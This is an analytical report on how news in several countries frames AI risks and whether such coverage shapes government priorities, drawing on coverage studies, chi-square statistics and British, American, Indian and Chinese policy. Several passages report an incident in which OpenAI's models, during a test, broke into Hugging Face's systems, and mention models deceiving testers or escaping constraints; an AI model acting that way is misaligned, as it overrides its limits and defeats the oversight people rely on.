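The third reading is that the warnings are a bid to shape regulation. When Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed American senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." *Regulatory capture* is when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. According to Fortune, LeCun thought frightening studies would lead to rules against open-source models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion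 article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same case from the political right, arguing that more regulation would entrench the company and undermine its rivals.

The best evidence for this view is that Amodei does campaign for regulation. But someone who was honestly afraid would do the same, and LeCun's employer had its own interest, since Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open models. In August 2026, Amodei called the choice between regulation and open models a false one and denied that he was responsible for the public's gloom about AI, though he admitted that the industry had a trust problem, according to Fortune (2026).

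The three readings are compatible, because a frightened executive can still notice that fear attracts investors and that certain rules would hurt a competitor. The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its warning. Support for testing requirements that would delay the company's own next model is stronger evidence of sincere concern than support only for licences that small rivals can't afford.

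Academics are also divided, so a reporter can't settle the matter by calling a professor. Krueger, Hinton and Bengio regard the danger as real. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear is misplaced. Bareis considers talk of apocalypse part of the hype, and the prominent figures he studied include Hinton and Bengio as well as Musk and Altman. Readers will see the view of whichever academic the reporter reaches first as an independent expert's verdict on the company's warning.

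## Which AI dangers the news of each country stresses

Companies, scientists, politicians and campaigners tend to talk about different dangers of AI, so the news might stress different dangers in countries where reporters quote different people. The most detailed comparison of these dangers is by Allaham and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to sort 12,385 articles that report harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Earlier studies mostly compared storylines or tone, but a few looked closely at risk, including a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan and colleagues and a later comparison of American and British coverage by Nguyen and Hekman.

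### From an article to a risk category

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts the dangers from 56 earlier lists into seven groups, its risk categories:

- *Socioeconomic and environmental harm*: lost or worse jobs, inequality, concentrated power, devalued creative work, reckless competition between developers, weak regulation and energy use
- *Malicious actors and misuse*: propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons and fraud
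- *Discrimination and toxicity*: unfair treatment of groups, and hateful or dangerous content
- *AI system safety, failures and limitations*: systems that pursue their own goals, have dangerous abilities, work badly or can't be explained
- *Misinformation*: false information that AI produces or spreads without anyone intending it
- *Privacy and security*: leaked personal data and attacks on AI systems themselves
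- *Human-computer interaction*: relying on AI too much, or handing it decisions that people should make

Cloning a politician's voice to mislead voters counts as misuse, while a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date by mistake counts as misinformation.

Allaham and colleagues searched a news database called GDELT for 40 terms. They took 31 from *New York Times* articles on AI and nine from news reports of AI failures. The list includes "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which must have brought in some articles with no AI in them. GPT-4o then worked through the 31,252 articles they could download:

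1. It decided whether an article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad, and found one in 20,935 articles.
2. It wrote a one-sentence summary of each harmful effect, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. It placed each harm in one of the seven categories, or in "other" if none fitted.

The researchers checked each step by hand. In the first step, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.82 against their own reading of 300 articles. They found an effect in 77% of that sample, while GPT-4o found one in 67% of the whole collection, so it probably missed some. In the second, they judged 48 of 50 lists of harms accurate. In the third, scores ranged from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1 for safety and failures, with 0.90 overall.

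### Six countries compared

The table gives the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mention each category. The columns add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

| | US | Britain | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting harm | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
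| Misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |

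News in the United States and South Africa stresses socioeconomic and environmental harm most, while news in the other four countries stresses misuse. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination features more in South African and Israeli news. They say they lack the local expertise to interpret individual countries, so their explanation is an informed guess.

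India's percentages are low in most rows, partly because its articles report fewer harms each, about 2.6 compared with 3.0 in the United States and 3.1 in Britain. Each danger's share of a country's category entries is a fairer comparison. By that measure, India stresses misuse the most, at 26%, compared with 25% in Australia, 24% in Britain and between 20% and 21% in the United States. This fits the long public argument over deepfakes in India.

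The table doesn't show how often a country's press reports harm. A newspaper that ran 50 hopeful stories about AI for every worrying one could have the same percentages as a newspaper that ran only worrying ones.

A few outlets also supply most of the articles from some countries. The *Jerusalem Post* accounts for 71% of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick*, a news site known for investigations, for 72% of the South African ones. The *Times of India* and the broadcaster NDTV supply 76% of India's. In the United States, where the sample has 69 outlets, *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC still supply 30% of the articles, which may help explain the attention to economic harm. The table's South African results mostly reflect one newsroom, and another South African outlet could have different priorities.

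### How large the differences are

Allaham and colleagues tested each row with a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with the counts expected if country made no difference. Across all six countries, 4,477 of the 12,385 articles (36.1%) reported socioeconomic or environmental harm. At that rate, about 454 of India's 1,255 articles would report it, but only 363 did. For each country, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. It does the same for the articles that didn't report this harm, then adds up all twelve results.

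The chi-square total is 54.76, and India contributes more than half of it. If country made no difference, a total above about 11 would occur only one time in twenty, so chance is a very poor explanation. But chi-square also grows with the number of articles. Ten times as many articles with the same percentages would give 547.6, although the countries would differ no more than they do now.

Cramér's V corrects for this:

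V = √[chi-square ÷ (N × (k − 1))]

N is the number of articles, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller. Here k is 2, because an article either reports the harm or doesn't. So V = √(54.76 ÷ 12,385), or about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means that country makes no difference and 1 means that country fully determines whether an article reports the harm. The share of the variation associated with country is V squared, which is less than half of one per cent. Knowing that an article is Indian rather than American therefore hardly helps in guessing whether it is about jobs or inequality.

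V is low partly because nearly two-thirds of the articles are American. With the same percentages but equal numbers of articles from all six countries, it would be about 0.13, which is still small. The percentages for the countries with the fewest articles are also imprecise. South Africa's 44.7% is based on 206 articles, so its margin of error runs from about 38% to 51%, and the lower end is close to the American figure.

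The other rows differ even less between countries. V is about 0.06 for misuse, 0.05 for discrimination and for safety, and 0.03 for misinformation and human-computer interaction. The researchers found no significant difference for privacy. The results for misinformation and human-computer interaction only just pass the usual significance threshold and would fail a stricter one that accounted for the seven tests.

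### Left and right in the United States

For at least some dangers, emphasis differs more between American outlets of different political leanings than between the six countries. Allaham and colleagues sorted the American outlets into five groups, from left (such as *Slate* and *Vox*) through "least biased" to right (such as the Daily Caller). They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that judges the leanings of news organisations. The two middle columns below give V, calculated from their chi-square results.

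| | V, six countries | V, five US political groups | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0.05 | 0.12 | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misuse | 0.06 | 0.10 | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 0.03 | 0.04 | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing outlets did, but they focused on different victims. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT might be biased against conservatives because its makers had trained it on Wikipedia. The left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect.

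Articles about misuse split the same way. Right-wing outlets warned that the government could use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets warned that AI could help far-right conspiracy theorists spread baseless claims of voter fraud. GPT-4o put these opposite complaints in the same category, so outlets with similar percentages can still disagree about what the danger is.

The safety category also combines very different worries. In Allaham and colleagues' examples, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with crude guardrails that users can easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity. The researchers did not count how often each kind of outlet raised each worry, so the examples can't show that right-wing outlets in general worried more about extinction.

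The right-wing group is also small, with roughly 460 articles, 430 of them from five sites. About a quarter came from NewsBusters, a site that exists to accuse the media of liberal bias, which helps explain why so many of the group's articles accuse chatbots of the same thing. The more moderate right-of-centre group, led by *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business, reported socioeconomic harm more often than any other group (40.2%). The "least biased" group is a poor measure of the American centre, because about a third of its articles came from Singapore's Channel NewsAsia and Britain's *Economist*.

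In Brennen and Nielsen's British study, discrimination was a theme of left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning American outlets also write about it, but from the opposite viewpoint. This political divide isn't universal, since a later British study of headlines, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found no strong polarisation.

These tables do not record who was speaking in any of the articles. A warning about lost jobs counts the same whether it came from a union, Dario Amodei or the reporter. So even the largest differences in the tables can't show that a newspaper stressed a danger because of the people it quoted.

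### More countries, and the moral of the story

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the work to 27 countries in six regions. It used the same database and period and a nearly identical method, but drew its categories from the harms that newspapers reported instead of starting with the experts' list. From most to least common, the categories were societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

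This order helps interpret the results for the six countries. Environmental harm comes last here, but the MIT list combines it with socioeconomic harm in the category that came first overall, so most of that category is probably about jobs, inequality and weak regulation, and little of it about power stations and water. Existential risk is also close to the bottom, which suggests the articles in the MIT safety category were mostly about unreliable or opaque systems.

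The study of 27 countries shares many articles with the study of six countries, so it isn't independent confirmation. It found 16,312 articles reporting harm, only about 4,000 more than the study of six, so many of the additional countries probably contributed very few. Its articles are again all in English and free to read online. The researchers also dropped outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check hadn't rated, which probably affected small outlets outside the West the most.

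Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the morals of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. One story about hospital software, for example, might teach readers to check a machine's advice, while another might teach them that hospitals without the software will fall behind. North American stories leaned more towards caution. This fits the studies by Ittefaq and colleagues and by Mota, who found more hope in newspapers from poorer countries. Unlike the table of six countries, this comparison includes the hopeful stories.

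A cautionary moral could be about many different dangers, though. An American newspaper could be more cautious than an Indian one about every danger and still rank the dangers in the same order.

### Regions and rivalry in early 2026

Carma's media analysis continues the comparison after October 2024 and adds continental Europe and China. Sanchis graded the risks in coverage from the first half of 2026 as low, medium or high impact. Coverage in most regions was moderate. European outlets presented the risks as the most severe, those in the Americas were measured, and those in the Middle East mostly described low or medium risks. Asian coverage was pragmatic, and Chinese outlets put the least emphasis on high-impact risks. However, *People's Daily* did print an interview in January 2026 in which Zeng Yi warned about superintelligence.

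These regional findings are weaker than they sound. Sanchis charts only the five markets with the most coverage in each region, which leaves out India and South Africa. The chart for "MENA and Africa" shows the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Jordan and Egypt. The charts give no percentages. The comment beside the European risk chart repeats word for word a comment on opportunities, and it describes Italy, which the risk chart doesn't include.

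Her list of the risks behind distrust of AI in the media is more precise, although it isn't split by country:

| Risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Job losses and large-scale automation | 20% |
| Misinformation, deepfakes or election interference | 19% |
| Cybercrime, hacking or fraud | 18% |
| Loss of privacy or more surveillance | 15% |
| AI beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% |
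| Bias and discrimination | 5% |
| Help with making biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% |

Discrimination ranked third of seven in the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied but seventh of eight in Carma's data. Carma's category is narrower because it leaves out toxic content, and its percentages are calculated from a different total, so the drop in rank is only a hint that newspapers have moved on to other dangers. Defence and law enforcement, by contrast, rose from under 1% of the AI uses in the 2025 coverage that Carma studied to 6% in early 2026, after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

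International rivalry was another major theme. Competition between China and the United States made up 41% of the "geopolitical flashpoints" in the coverage, ahead of the Iran conflict (17%), export controls (16%) and the race to make semiconductors (9%). Taiwan made up less than 1%, although its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Sanchis doesn't say what share of all AI coverage mentioned a flashpoint.

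Newspapers covered this rivalry well before the surge in political coverage that Mota found after ChatGPT's release. In early 2022, Nguyen and Hekman published a comparison of how the *Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* framed China and the United States in AI news. The paper's title refers to a possible "new arms race".

The rivalry is hard to place among the seven risk categories. The MIT list includes a race in which developers rush to release unsafe systems. But a politician who warns about China usually means that his own country might lose, and the list has no category for falling behind. A newspaper could print that warning every day and hardly affect a count of AI risks, even though it would be telling its readers that the danger is moving too slowly.

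### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI labs have a trust problem* that some commentators compared the story to the plot of *The Terminator*, while other people suspected a publicity stunt by OpenAI.

The event doesn't fit easily into either of the lists above. If criminals had used AI to break in, GPT-4o would presumably have classified the story as misuse and Carma as cybercrime. Because the models did it themselves during a test, it is also a failure of control. In the first half of the year, Sanchis had found cybercrime, misinformation, weapons and surveillance overtaking the loss of human oversight, the leading risk in 2025. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that coverage of the break-in began as a cybersecurity story and grew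 into a wider one about systems beyond human control.

Doglu, who writes for a public relations trade site, was summarising Carma's third-quarter report, *Progress Under Pressure*, by Sanchis and Vera Santos. Its figures continue those from the two earlier reports:

| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12,000 | 6,006 | 3,481 |
| Markets | 37 | 45 | 44 |
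| AI as a risk | 28% | 33% | 41% |
| AI as an opportunity | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| Positive articles | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced articles | 26% | 12% | 32% |

In the half-year report, the 41% for risk is a share of the mentions that cite either a risk or an opportunity, not of all AI articles. The risk and opportunity figures therefore add up to 100%. An article that only describes a new data centre might count towards neither.

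After July, positive coverage fell by 15 points, but balanced coverage rose by 20, so negative and purely factual articles together fell from 41% to 36%. The press therefore didn't simply turn hostile. Doglu thinks the same stories now combine enthusiasm and scrutiny, which seems right. But the share of balanced articles had halved and then nearly tripled within a year, so Carma may have applied its labels differently from one report to the next.

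The break-in plausibly explains some, but not all, of the jump in risk coverage. The share had already risen by five points before July, and that rise began while Carma was adding markets. Other alarming stories came later in the quarter, including September warnings from Anthropic researchers and OpenAI's chief scientist. That month, fear and concern (38%) outweighed excitement (32%) among the emotions Carma detected in the coverage. Weekly figures could show whether the jump began with the July disclosures or the September warnings.

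The worldwide total also can't show whether newspapers in every country drew the same lesson from the break-in. A count of risks would group Zhong Yan's article, which used the break-in to argue against American policy, with one that compared the models to the Terminator.

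## Whether the voices in the news shape what governments prioritise

The Hugging Face break-in changed what newspapers wrote about AI. It is harder to tell whether it changed what governments did, because coverage can influence a government in several ways, and who is quoted matters more in some of these than in others.

### Routes from a newspaper to a minister

News coverage most familiarly shapes government priorities through voters, because politicians who want their votes respond to the worries that agenda setting has raised. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites Swedish research in which heavily covered issues came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues with little coverage did not. But politicians may not wait for voters to react. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) argue in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* that the most important factor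 is whether politicians believe the news influences the public. For example, a minister who assumes that everyone has read about the latest deepfake scam may respond to it before voters show any concern.

Coverage can also influence politicians directly, because they follow the news more closely than most people. Quoted experts are most likely to matter here, since a legislator may know little else about the subject. But a reporter's own findings can matter more than anyone's opinion. Allaham and colleagues mention the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which journalists helped expose that the authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

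Officials may also choose witnesses and advisers they know from the news, though they would often have heard of these people anyway. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments. His research probably explains both that role and his many appearances in the press.

Governments can also influence the news. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) online at 15:14, with Andy Burnham's warning that humans must keep control of AI. By 16:30, ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) had carried the warning to American readers. Counting that story as press pressure on the British government would be misleading, because it reported the government's own words.

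The rival explanation is that companies persuade governments in private and newspapers hardly matter. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, found in *Generative Influence* (2026) that software and service companies had 1,448 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, on behalf of 200 clients. Across all industries, it counted more than 3,500, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. These are head counts, so a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on it all year. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. News coverage of AI grew quickly at the same time, and ChatGPT may have caused both increases.

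### What research on other issues has found

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the news sets politicians' priorities. Of the 19 studies that Walgrave and Van Aelst compared, eight found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. They traced much of the disagreement to whether researchers had measured the *symbolic* agenda (speeches, debates and press releases) or the *substantial* one (laws, budgets and administrative decisions). Every researcher who found a strong effect had measured something symbolic, such as the subjects American presidents mentioned in public. Those who looked at legislation or spending found much weaker effects.

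A minister can express concern about deepfakes the same afternoon a story appears, but a law needs drafting, votes and money. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect fast reactions to be mostly symbolic and substantial ones to take longer.

AI meets several of the conditions under which researchers expect news coverage to affect what governments prioritise. It is a new issue, so many politicians have no settled position and are still looking for information. Much of it is also *unobtrusive*, meaning that people depend on the news to know about it. Commuters notice a late train themselves, but they won't notice a model that deceives its testers. Coverage also has more effect when it is negative or when an event is dramatic enough to become a crisis.

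AI does not fit some of the other conditions under which news coverage influences governments. Coverage has more effect when one office is clearly responsible, but several ministries usually share responsibility for AI, and in the United States the states deal with it too. Clear coverage that points to a solution also has more effect than coverage full of caveats, but the experts quoted on AI disagree about which dangers are real. During election campaigns, parties mostly set the agenda and the media follow, so reporters' choice of AI experts probably matters least just before a vote.

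Even a strong newspaper effect can be indirect. One of the 19 studies found that the *New York Times* influenced Congress only through ABC's television news. In such a case, counting the people quoted in print would miss the coverage that reached politicians. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* reports more than 30 further studies between 2005 and 2015, and most researchers now ask when the news matters instead of whether it does. Van Aelst's (2014) review, *Media, political agendas and public policy*, adds that the news lets politicians, the public and others respond to one another on a few shared issues. An AI story may therefore have to compete with a hospital crisis for a minister's attention, however good its sources are.

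### AI in the *New York Times* and in Congress

For AI, only one study seems to have tested the link over time. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, worked with weekly counts from 2017 to 2019. He used 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 4.9 million tweets by anyone who used the hashtag #AI. In simplified form, his first model is:

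tweets by Congress this week = baseline + b × articles this week + effects carried over from earlier weeks

A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage was associated with 0.87 more tweets from Congress a week, a 13% increase on the reported average of 6.66. But the reported total of 1,477 tweets works out at about nine a week, so the true increase may be closer to 9%. A one-standard-deviation rise in Congress's tweets was associated with 8.5% more articles.

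This model compares counts from the same week, so it can't show which came first. His second model follows all three groups at once and uses the two previous weeks to predict the next, so it can show the order. In that model, the newspaper's influence on Congress was borderline, and the margin of error included zero. The evidence is therefore weakest on the most important question, whether coverage came before the politicians' interest.

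The results differed by subject. Coverage of AI's economic promise was associated with 18% more tweets from Congress about it. The estimate for ethical problems was 14%, as large as the one for AI in general, but it was not statistically significant. A bigger sample might have confirmed it. Coverage of competition with China had almost no link with Congress's tweets about it (4%), yet competition rose from about none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter of them. Legislators apparently took up the subject for reasons other than the *Times*'s coverage. Schiff suggests that they were listening to military and geopolitical experts.

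Schiff found a stronger link between the hashtag tweets and Congress (22%), which he describes as the public's influence. But he acknowledges that people who tweet about AI are an unusual group, more interested in innovation than in ethics. Many of them presumably work in the industry, so some of the influence he attributes to the public may be the industry's.

Tweets are a highly symbolic form of politics, and studies that compare the timing of AI coverage with the timing of bills are hard to find. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a separate study of how the early American AI agenda took shape, Schiff found that general statements about ethics often failed to become specific policies. Experts still dominated the proposed solutions, despite widespread calls to involve the public.

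The best evidence of cause comes from an experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2024), reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, each randomly assigned one type of message. Some got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and others got only a description of the think tank. The researchers registered their plans in advance, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, and recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

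Stories raised this engagement by 30% over the plain description, and expert information did about as well. Stories about social harm worked as well as stories about the economy or China. Random assignment means that the messages caused the difference. But clicking on a think tank's email is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote or respond to a newspaper article. The experiment also didn't vary the speaker, so it can't show whether a legislator would listen to a chief executive more than to a professor.

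### Witnesses and advisers

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She counts 21 witnesses when describing her method but later says that ten of 16 participants came from industry. Industry therefore supplied roughly half of the witnesses or more, similar to its share of the people quoted in many newspapers.

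Her best evidence of influence is that witnesses' claims reappeared without their caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems weren't yet capable of it. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Another of her examples is weaker. Nvidia's William Dally and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both men were probably repeating a cliché.

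Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave graver warnings, also testified. Both had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal took their warnings seriously and accepted that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause because he didn't think it would happen.

The choice of witnesses also depends on who runs the committee. Leach's hearings took place while Democrats controlled the Senate. At a House hearing in May 2025, members discussed whether European rules hurt American firms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supplied a witness, concluded from another hearing that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress. At a 2026 hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help", industry witnesses told senators that AI would fill labour shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches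 AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). When a chair invites witnesses who suit the theme, the hearing reflects the chair's existing priorities, much as Bennett's indexing hypothesis describes for the news.

Scientific advisers come from a wider range of organisations than the experts quoted in newspapers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reviewers from 30 civil society bodies and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whereas newspapers quote civil society far less than industry. However, the report's civil society category is broad enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, and reviewers comment on a text that others write.

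Such reports can reach legislators without help from reporters. A House of Lords Library briefing on how humans might lose control of AI cites the 2025 edition to explain the danger. The briefing also quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who thought it reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

### What four governments put first

If newspapers set governments' priorities, the dangers each government names first should resemble those in its country's news. The table compares official statements and programmes from 2025 and 2026 with the coverage counts by Allaham and colleagues and by Carma.

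| Country | What the government puts first | What the news stressed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | losing the AI race, and rules that slow American companies | jobs, inequality and other socioeconomic harm; China in Carma's count of geopolitical flashpoints | partial |
| Britain | AI that people can no longer control | misuse, closely followed by socioeconomic harm | poor |
| India | growth and skills; among dangers, deepfakes | misuse | good on dangers |
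| China | political stability and the Party's hold on power | little emphasis on high-impact risks | unclear |

The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, Legis1 reports. Counts of AI harms have no category for falling behind other countries, so how well American priorities match the voices in the news depends on whether one looks at harms or at geopolitics.

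Trump revoked his predecessor's orders on AI safety on his first day in office. The election changed the government's priorities faster than news coverage usually changes. States also have their own priorities. The state committees in *Regulating AI* seldom mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, although their members read much the same national news as members of Congress.

The best guide to the Indian government's priorities is the programme of the February 2026 summit, which was mostly about innovation and growth. The match between news and policy on deepfakes goes back to the government's campaign against them from late 2023. Ministers and newspapers took up the subject after the same video of a film star, so the video may have prompted both. In China, the state security minister's essay of September 2026 put political stability first, while the *Qiushi* essay in November extended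 to human survival. A match between Chinese news and policy would be weak evidence that the news influences policy, since the Party directs both.

The coverage figures by country mostly end in October 2024, a year or two before these statements, so even a good match between them would be weak evidence that news coverage shapes priorities. The dangers in the news differ only slightly between countries, while the governments' priorities differ a great deal. This is an argument against a strong newspaper effect, since such similar coverage can't explain much of the difference in priorities. Elections, security services and each country's place in the AI industry probably matter more. The counts leave out the Hindi dailies, though, and including them might change the result for India.

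### Britain, from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Britain is the best case for the influence of expert warnings, because the order of events is unusually clear. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In May, on a trip to Japan, he promised "guardrails" for the technology. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the threats included job losses and disinformation, shortly after BT announced it would cut up to 55,000 jobs. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's statement on the meeting mentioned "existential threats".

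The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction six days later. In early June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September, his deputy, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that the summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023).

A week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak read the extinction statement aloud in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He listed the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism and crime, and finally loss of control, which he called unlikely but extreme. The list no longer included job losses. He repeated the warning about losing control, and his wish not to be alarmist, in an article for The Irish Times (2023).

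Sunak also explained why he was acting, arguing that leaders had a responsibility to take these risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of them. This is good evidence that the warnings mattered, though a politician's stated reasons are never complete. It is weaker evidence that newspapers mattered, because he had heard from the company heads in person before the statement came out, and he had set up his taskforce even earlier. Newspapers may have mattered mainly by making the warnings so prominent that a prime minister had to answer them.

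*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The order of events fits this explanation, but Cheung used methods that highlight the role of ideas, so she was likely to conclude that ideas mattered. Sunak also wanted Britain to host AI companies and lead on safety, and a summit served both aims. Like Blumenthal, he accepted the danger but not the tougher remedies. He refused to "rush to regulate" and founded the AI Safety Institute to test new models.

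In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Its remit under Sunak had included bias and misinformation, but the renamed institute would not focus on bias. The coverage figures do not explain this change, since about a fifth of the British articles on AI harm up to October 2024 mentioned discrimination or toxic content. Labour had replaced Sunak's government in July 2024, and an administration less inclined to regulate had taken office in Washington a few weeks before the renaming. Days before it, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The changes of government are more likely explanations than the news coverage, although no public record proves that either was decisive.

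The institute then became a source of warnings itself. On 29 November 2026, its director and research director wrote to Burnham that developers had no known way to make sure a model consistently did what they intended, and that they doubted current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The next day, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. The government pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced models and protecting public services, so part of its response was substantial.

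The Prime Minister's Office attributes Burnham's view to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend and planned to call Sam Altman. All three are among the most prominent people in worldwide news coverage of AI, but Burnham sought them out because they run the laboratories, and would probably have done so without the coverage. The experts of 2023 may have had their most lasting effect through the institute, which could brief a prime minister of another party three years later without going through the press.

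### The break-in at Hugging Face

Four months before the break-in, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis. It recommended giving AI safety institutes a formal role in the response and ensuring that officials, technical experts and communicators could explain a crisis in ways that would win public support for action. This advice assumes that people will disagree about what an event means, as they did in July 2026.

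That summer, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in the Westminster magazine *The House*, called for a worldwide ban and argued that Britain must prepare for AI that even its creators can't reliably control. On *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan attacked American policy over the break-in, mainly to discredit Washington.

There are good reasons to think that the break-in could move governments more than any quoted expert. To act on a warning about loss of control, a minister has to trust a forecast that other experts reject. Here the minister has a fact to deal with, because a company admitted, against its own interest, that its models broke into someone else's systems. The break-in was also a security incident, and Schiff found that early American policymakers paid little attention to events that showed social or ethical harm compared with economic and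 geopolitical ones. A break-in may therefore get more attention than a wrongful arrest.

The evidence that it influenced governments is weak, however. Burnham made his call more than four months later, and the announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face. It mentions instead an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible. The *Qiushi* essay's claim that models already show signs of escaping human constraints fits the break-in, but its author could have had other incidents in mind.

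September's warnings from Anthropic researchers and OpenAI's chief scientist came in between, so the effect of the break-in is hard to separate from the effect of the experts. Parliamentary records would help. If mentions of losing control jumped in the last week of July and then held steady through September, the break-in would be the better explanation. A second jump in September would point to the experts, or at least show that the break-in had made legislators more willing to listen to them.

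### What would show that coverage changes policy

To show that news coverage influences lawmaking, a study must at least show that the coverage came first, over a period that suits the pace of lawmaking. A legislator may start drafting months before a bill becomes public, so Schiff's two-week window would miss most of the process. American states offer a better test. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, according to the R Street Institute, and states have their own newspapers. A researcher could sort the bills by the danger they address, then check whether states whose newspapers had stressed a danger the year before were more likely to legislate on it. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, which would have to allow for lobbying and party control. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how early American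 AI policymaking, at first apparently bipartisan, became partisan.

Comparing similar countries is difficult when their main AI laws are made elsewhere. In Sweden, academics wrote more than twice as many of the opinion articles examined in *Setting the AI Agenda* as politicians did, so they appear to lead the debate. But the main AI law came from the European Union, so their articles could have shaped Swedish voters' opinions without affecting the law that applies in Sweden. Australia and Canada would make a better pair, since each can write its own AI laws.

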